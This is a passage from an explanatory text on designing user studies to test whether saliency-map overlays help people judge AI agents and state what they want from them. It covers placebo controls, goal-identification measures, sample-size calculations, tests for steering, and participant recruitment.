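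Nguyen and colleagues got a less favourable result when they used as a control a program that highlights the main object in any picture, whichever classifier is under test. On ordinary photographs, the classifier alone was right 80.8 per cent of the time. People deciding whether to accept its labels were right 84.8 per cent of the time when they saw only its confidence score, and up to 88.8 per cent when they also saw a heatmap. Heatmaps from the object-finding program helped about as much as heatmaps that explained the classifier. In the full test, which also included images altered to fool the classifier, people were right 72.6 per cent of the time with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which explains the classifier, and 72.1 per cent with those from the object-finding program.

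A map of the main object contains information about the picture, so it can help someone decide whether a label is right by drawing their attention to the bird instead of the branch. This makes it a good control for testing whether an overlay conveys anything about the model, but a poor one for testing whether any coloured layer would have helped.

Placebo maps also have to look credible. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. If a placebo map highlights empty sky, people may do badly because they think the system is broken, which would make the real map seem more useful than it is.

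For an agent in a game, researchers could use a randomly chosen agent's map of the same screen. The map would have the same style and highlight the same sorts of objects, but researchers would choose it without regard to which agent the viewer has to judge.

### A sound test of judging

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should evaluate an explanation by its *actionability*, meaning its ability to change what people do. Towers and colleagues cite a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents included a user study. Gyevnar and Towers propose the following measures for people who want to find out what an agent is doing.

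| Measure | What the participant does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predicts the agent's next move or moves | Reveals little about behaviour over hundreds of moves |
| Goal | Picks the agent's goal from a list | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | Picks what the agent wants to achieve in the next few moves | No agreed way to establish the right answer |
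| Change of situation | Says what would have to change for the agent to act differently | Finding the smallest such change takes much computation |
| Time taken | Answers any of these questions against a hidden clock | Very noisy |

The paper illustrates its proposed measures with an invented world in which a soldier protects farmers from skeletons. A participant might be asked whether the soldier wants to protect the farmers, only kill skeletons, or die as soon as possible. For people who work alongside an agent, the paper suggests measuring the team's score and how often its members get in each other's way. It does not test any of these measures on people. It also notes that each measure restricts which explanations researchers can test. For instance, an explanation that states the goal in words would give away the answer to the question about goals.

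Whichever task researchers choose, they need to know the right answer, and the surest way is to train the agent on a goal they have chosen themselves. In the invented game with keys and doors, they could reward one agent for keys and another for red doors. They should then move the keys away from the doors and confirm that the two agents go to different places, since an agent may not learn the goal it was rewarded for.

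Each participant should see the real overlay, a placebo map or no overlay, and everyone should see the same scenes for the same length of time. Gyevnar and Towers recommend a group without explanations because people may do better or worse than chance for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Colin and colleagues assigned each person to one condition, which prevents practice with one display from improving the results for the next. In the wolf and fox tasks, they also chose images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which meant that someone who assumed it was always right would score no better than chance.

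Colin and colleagues hid the maps during the test so that people couldn't simply read the classifier's answers from them. If a method tinted the whole picture red whenever the classifier answered "wolf", for example, people could predict every answer from the tint without learning anything about the classifier. Hiding the maps is less suitable for testing whether someone can read a goal from an overlay, but researchers can check for such shortcuts by asking people to name the goal from the map's colours alone, without the game underneath.

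Participants should also not know which fault to look for. A list of possible goals tells people what to consider, so it should come after an open question, such as whether they would let the agent run and why. Some of the agents should have no fault. Suppose people without overlays reject 40 per cent of the faulty agents and 30 per cent of the sound ones, while people with overlays reject 70 and 60 per cent. People with overlays catch more faults, but the gap between faulty and sound agents is still 10 points, so the overlays have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling the two apart.

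Participants should state their confidence in each answer, because a single rating at the end cannot show whether they were sure of the right answers or the wrong ones. If an overlay raises confidence from 50 to 70 per cent but leaves accuracy at 35 per cent, its users are worse off because they will check fewer of their mistakes.

### How many answers are enough

Suppose participants choose among four goals, so that guessing gives 25 per cent right answers, and the researchers want to detect an overlay that raises this to 35 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing an effect where there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of finding a real one. To compare a single group with the known chance rate, they need

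n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

independent answers, where p₀ is 0.25 and p₁ is 0.35. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent. This gives (0.849 + 0.401)² / 0.01, or about 156 answers.

But people may not score exactly 25 per cent without the overlay, so researchers have to compare two groups and estimate both rates. With p̄ as the average of the two rates, 0.30, each group needs

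n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

or about 328 answers. A third group with placebo maps brings the total to 984. If the placebo maps themselves raise accuracy to 30 per cent, telling the real overlay from the placebo takes nearly 1,400 answers in each group, because halving a difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

These figures assume that every answer is independent. Four answers from one person usually aren't, because they share her eyesight, her patience and her ideas about the game. Someone who believes that every agent wants to survive will give the same answer each time, and asking her again adds almost no information. If each person gives m answers and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, researchers have to multiply the number of answers by

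1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ρ = 0.2, the comparison of 35 with 25 per cent works out as follows.

| Questions per person | Answers needed in each group | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 328 | 328 |
| 4 | about 525 | about 132 |
| 16 | about 1,312 | 82 |

Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people needed, but never below 328 × 0.2, or about 66 per group. The true ρ is unknown until someone runs a pilot. The analysis also has to account for repeated answers from the same person, for example by giving each participant her own baseline, as Kares and colleagues did. Answers about the same screen can also be correlated, so a study needs many different screens.

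### A test of stating

None of these tests shows whether an overlay helps people say what they want, because there is no planted right answer to compare their wishes with. Researchers can instead build what people ask for and check whether they like it. The proposed design below combines elements of the experiments on judging and on teaching robots.

1. **Record the wishes before the overlay.** People watch the plain system in several situations. They write down what it should do differently, and choose between pairs of recordings.
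2. **Assign the displays at random.** One group sees the real overlay on the same situations, one sees placebo maps, and one watches the plain recordings again.
3. **Record the wishes again**, with the same questions. Repeat this a week later without any overlay.
4. **Score the wishes.** The raters do not know which group a wish came from or whether the person wrote it before or after the overlay.
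5. **Build two systems for each person**, one from her earlier wishes and one from her later ones.
6. **Let her judge them blind.** She watches both systems in new situations, without overlays and in random order, and picks the one she would rather have.

The group that rewatches the plain recordings is essential because people may express themselves better the second time just from having had longer to think.

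A wish is specific if other people can tell whether a system fulfils it. Two raters could measure this by reading the wish and independently marking which of 20 recordings satisfy it. They might agree on 11 recordings for "the alarm is too sensitive", hardly more than by guessing, and on 18 for "stay quiet when I squint into the sun". A specific wish can still be a poor one. An overlay that highlights the driver's sunglasses could lead people to make very precise requests about sunglasses when they care much more about something else.

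Stability measures whether people still hold the same wishes later. If someone states three wishes after seeing the overlay and three a week later, and two are the same, they have stated four different wishes in total and repeated two, so the overlap is 0.5. The groups without real overlays show how much people change their minds anyway.

Training two systems for every participant would be expensive. In a game, researchers could instead train agents with different reward functions beforehand and select the closest match to each set of wishes. Whoever makes the match should not know which set came first. If both sets lead to the same agent, the overlay made no practical difference for that participant, even if the second set reads much better.

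The last step depends on comparing the groups. If 62 per cent of people with the real overlay prefer the system built from their later wishes, but so do 60 per cent of people who only watched the recordings again, nearly all of the benefit came from the second attempt. Detecting even a 10-point difference, such as 60 against 50 per cent, would take about 387 people per group. The recordings must show consequences as well as moves, because people who don't know how a game awards points can pick an agent that fails at what they want.

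### Detecting steering

A person may like a system built from the wishes she stated after seeing an overlay because the overlay helped her discover what she wanted, or because it changed what she wanted. To separate these, researchers could show two groups the same agent in the same scenes with different placebo maps, one highlighting the enemies and the other highlighting the keys. Neither map carries information about the agent, so if each group's wishes follow what its map highlights, the highlighting is influencing those wishes.

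Suppose 40 per cent of the people whose maps highlight enemies ask for something about enemies, but only 15 per cent of the people whose maps highlight keys do. The maps have then changed the wishes of a quarter of the participants. A team could run this check before the full test, because detecting a difference this large takes only about 49 people per group. Comparing a real map with a placebo would be less conclusive, since people may have good reason to change their wishes when they learn something true about the agent.

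An arbitrary map can still remind someone of a wish she really has. After the last questionnaire, researchers should tell participants that the map was arbitrary and ask which wishes they want to keep. A player who still wants fewer enemies has probably discovered a real preference, while one who drops the request was probably steered by the map. Some people will defend a wish just because they have already stated it, so the share of wishes dropped is a minimum estimate of steering.

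### Whom to recruit

Crowdworkers make large studies affordable. Colin and colleagues paid $1.40 for five to eight minutes of work and put the cost of evaluating one method on one task at about $50. Researchers usually have to filter out careless answers, which changes the sample. In their experiment on everyday images, Nguyen and colleagues kept only people who answered all ten check questions correctly. Such a group is probably more attentive than the public who would see the overlay.

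Students and technical graduates are easier to instruct. Kares and colleagues chose technical graduates because participants had to understand saliency maps reasonably well, and because such people might one day assess AI models. Their results are useful for that purpose, but a patient or a driver might get less from the same maps.

Domain experts know things that laypeople and AI experts don't, and this can change the result. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, laypeople were more accurate than the classifier alone on photographs of everyday things. On dog breeds, which most of them did not know well, they were less accurate than the classifier alone, with or without heatmaps. A dog breeder might have done better than the classifier on both. The study also tested 11 AI experts, whose results can show how developers use a heatmap but not how a radiologist would.

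There is little direct evidence on how much these differences matter. Müller found few studies that compared groups of people, and Towers and colleagues concluded that age, education and prior knowledge of AI or of Ms. Pacman did not predict who would identify an agent's goal. However, all their participants were crowdworkers, and most of the explanations worked poorly for everyone, so any differences would have been hard to detect.

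The choice of participants matters even more when testing whether an overlay helps people state what they want from an AI system. Eiband and colleagues had people plan meals for an imagined mother so that their own tastes would not affect the results. That is sensible in a study of trust, but a study of what people want has to measure participants' own wishes. A crowdworker who pretends to drive a lorry at night can show whether an overlay makes a given request clearer, but only people who drive lorries at night can say what they want from a drowsiness alarm and whether the one built to their wishes is any better.
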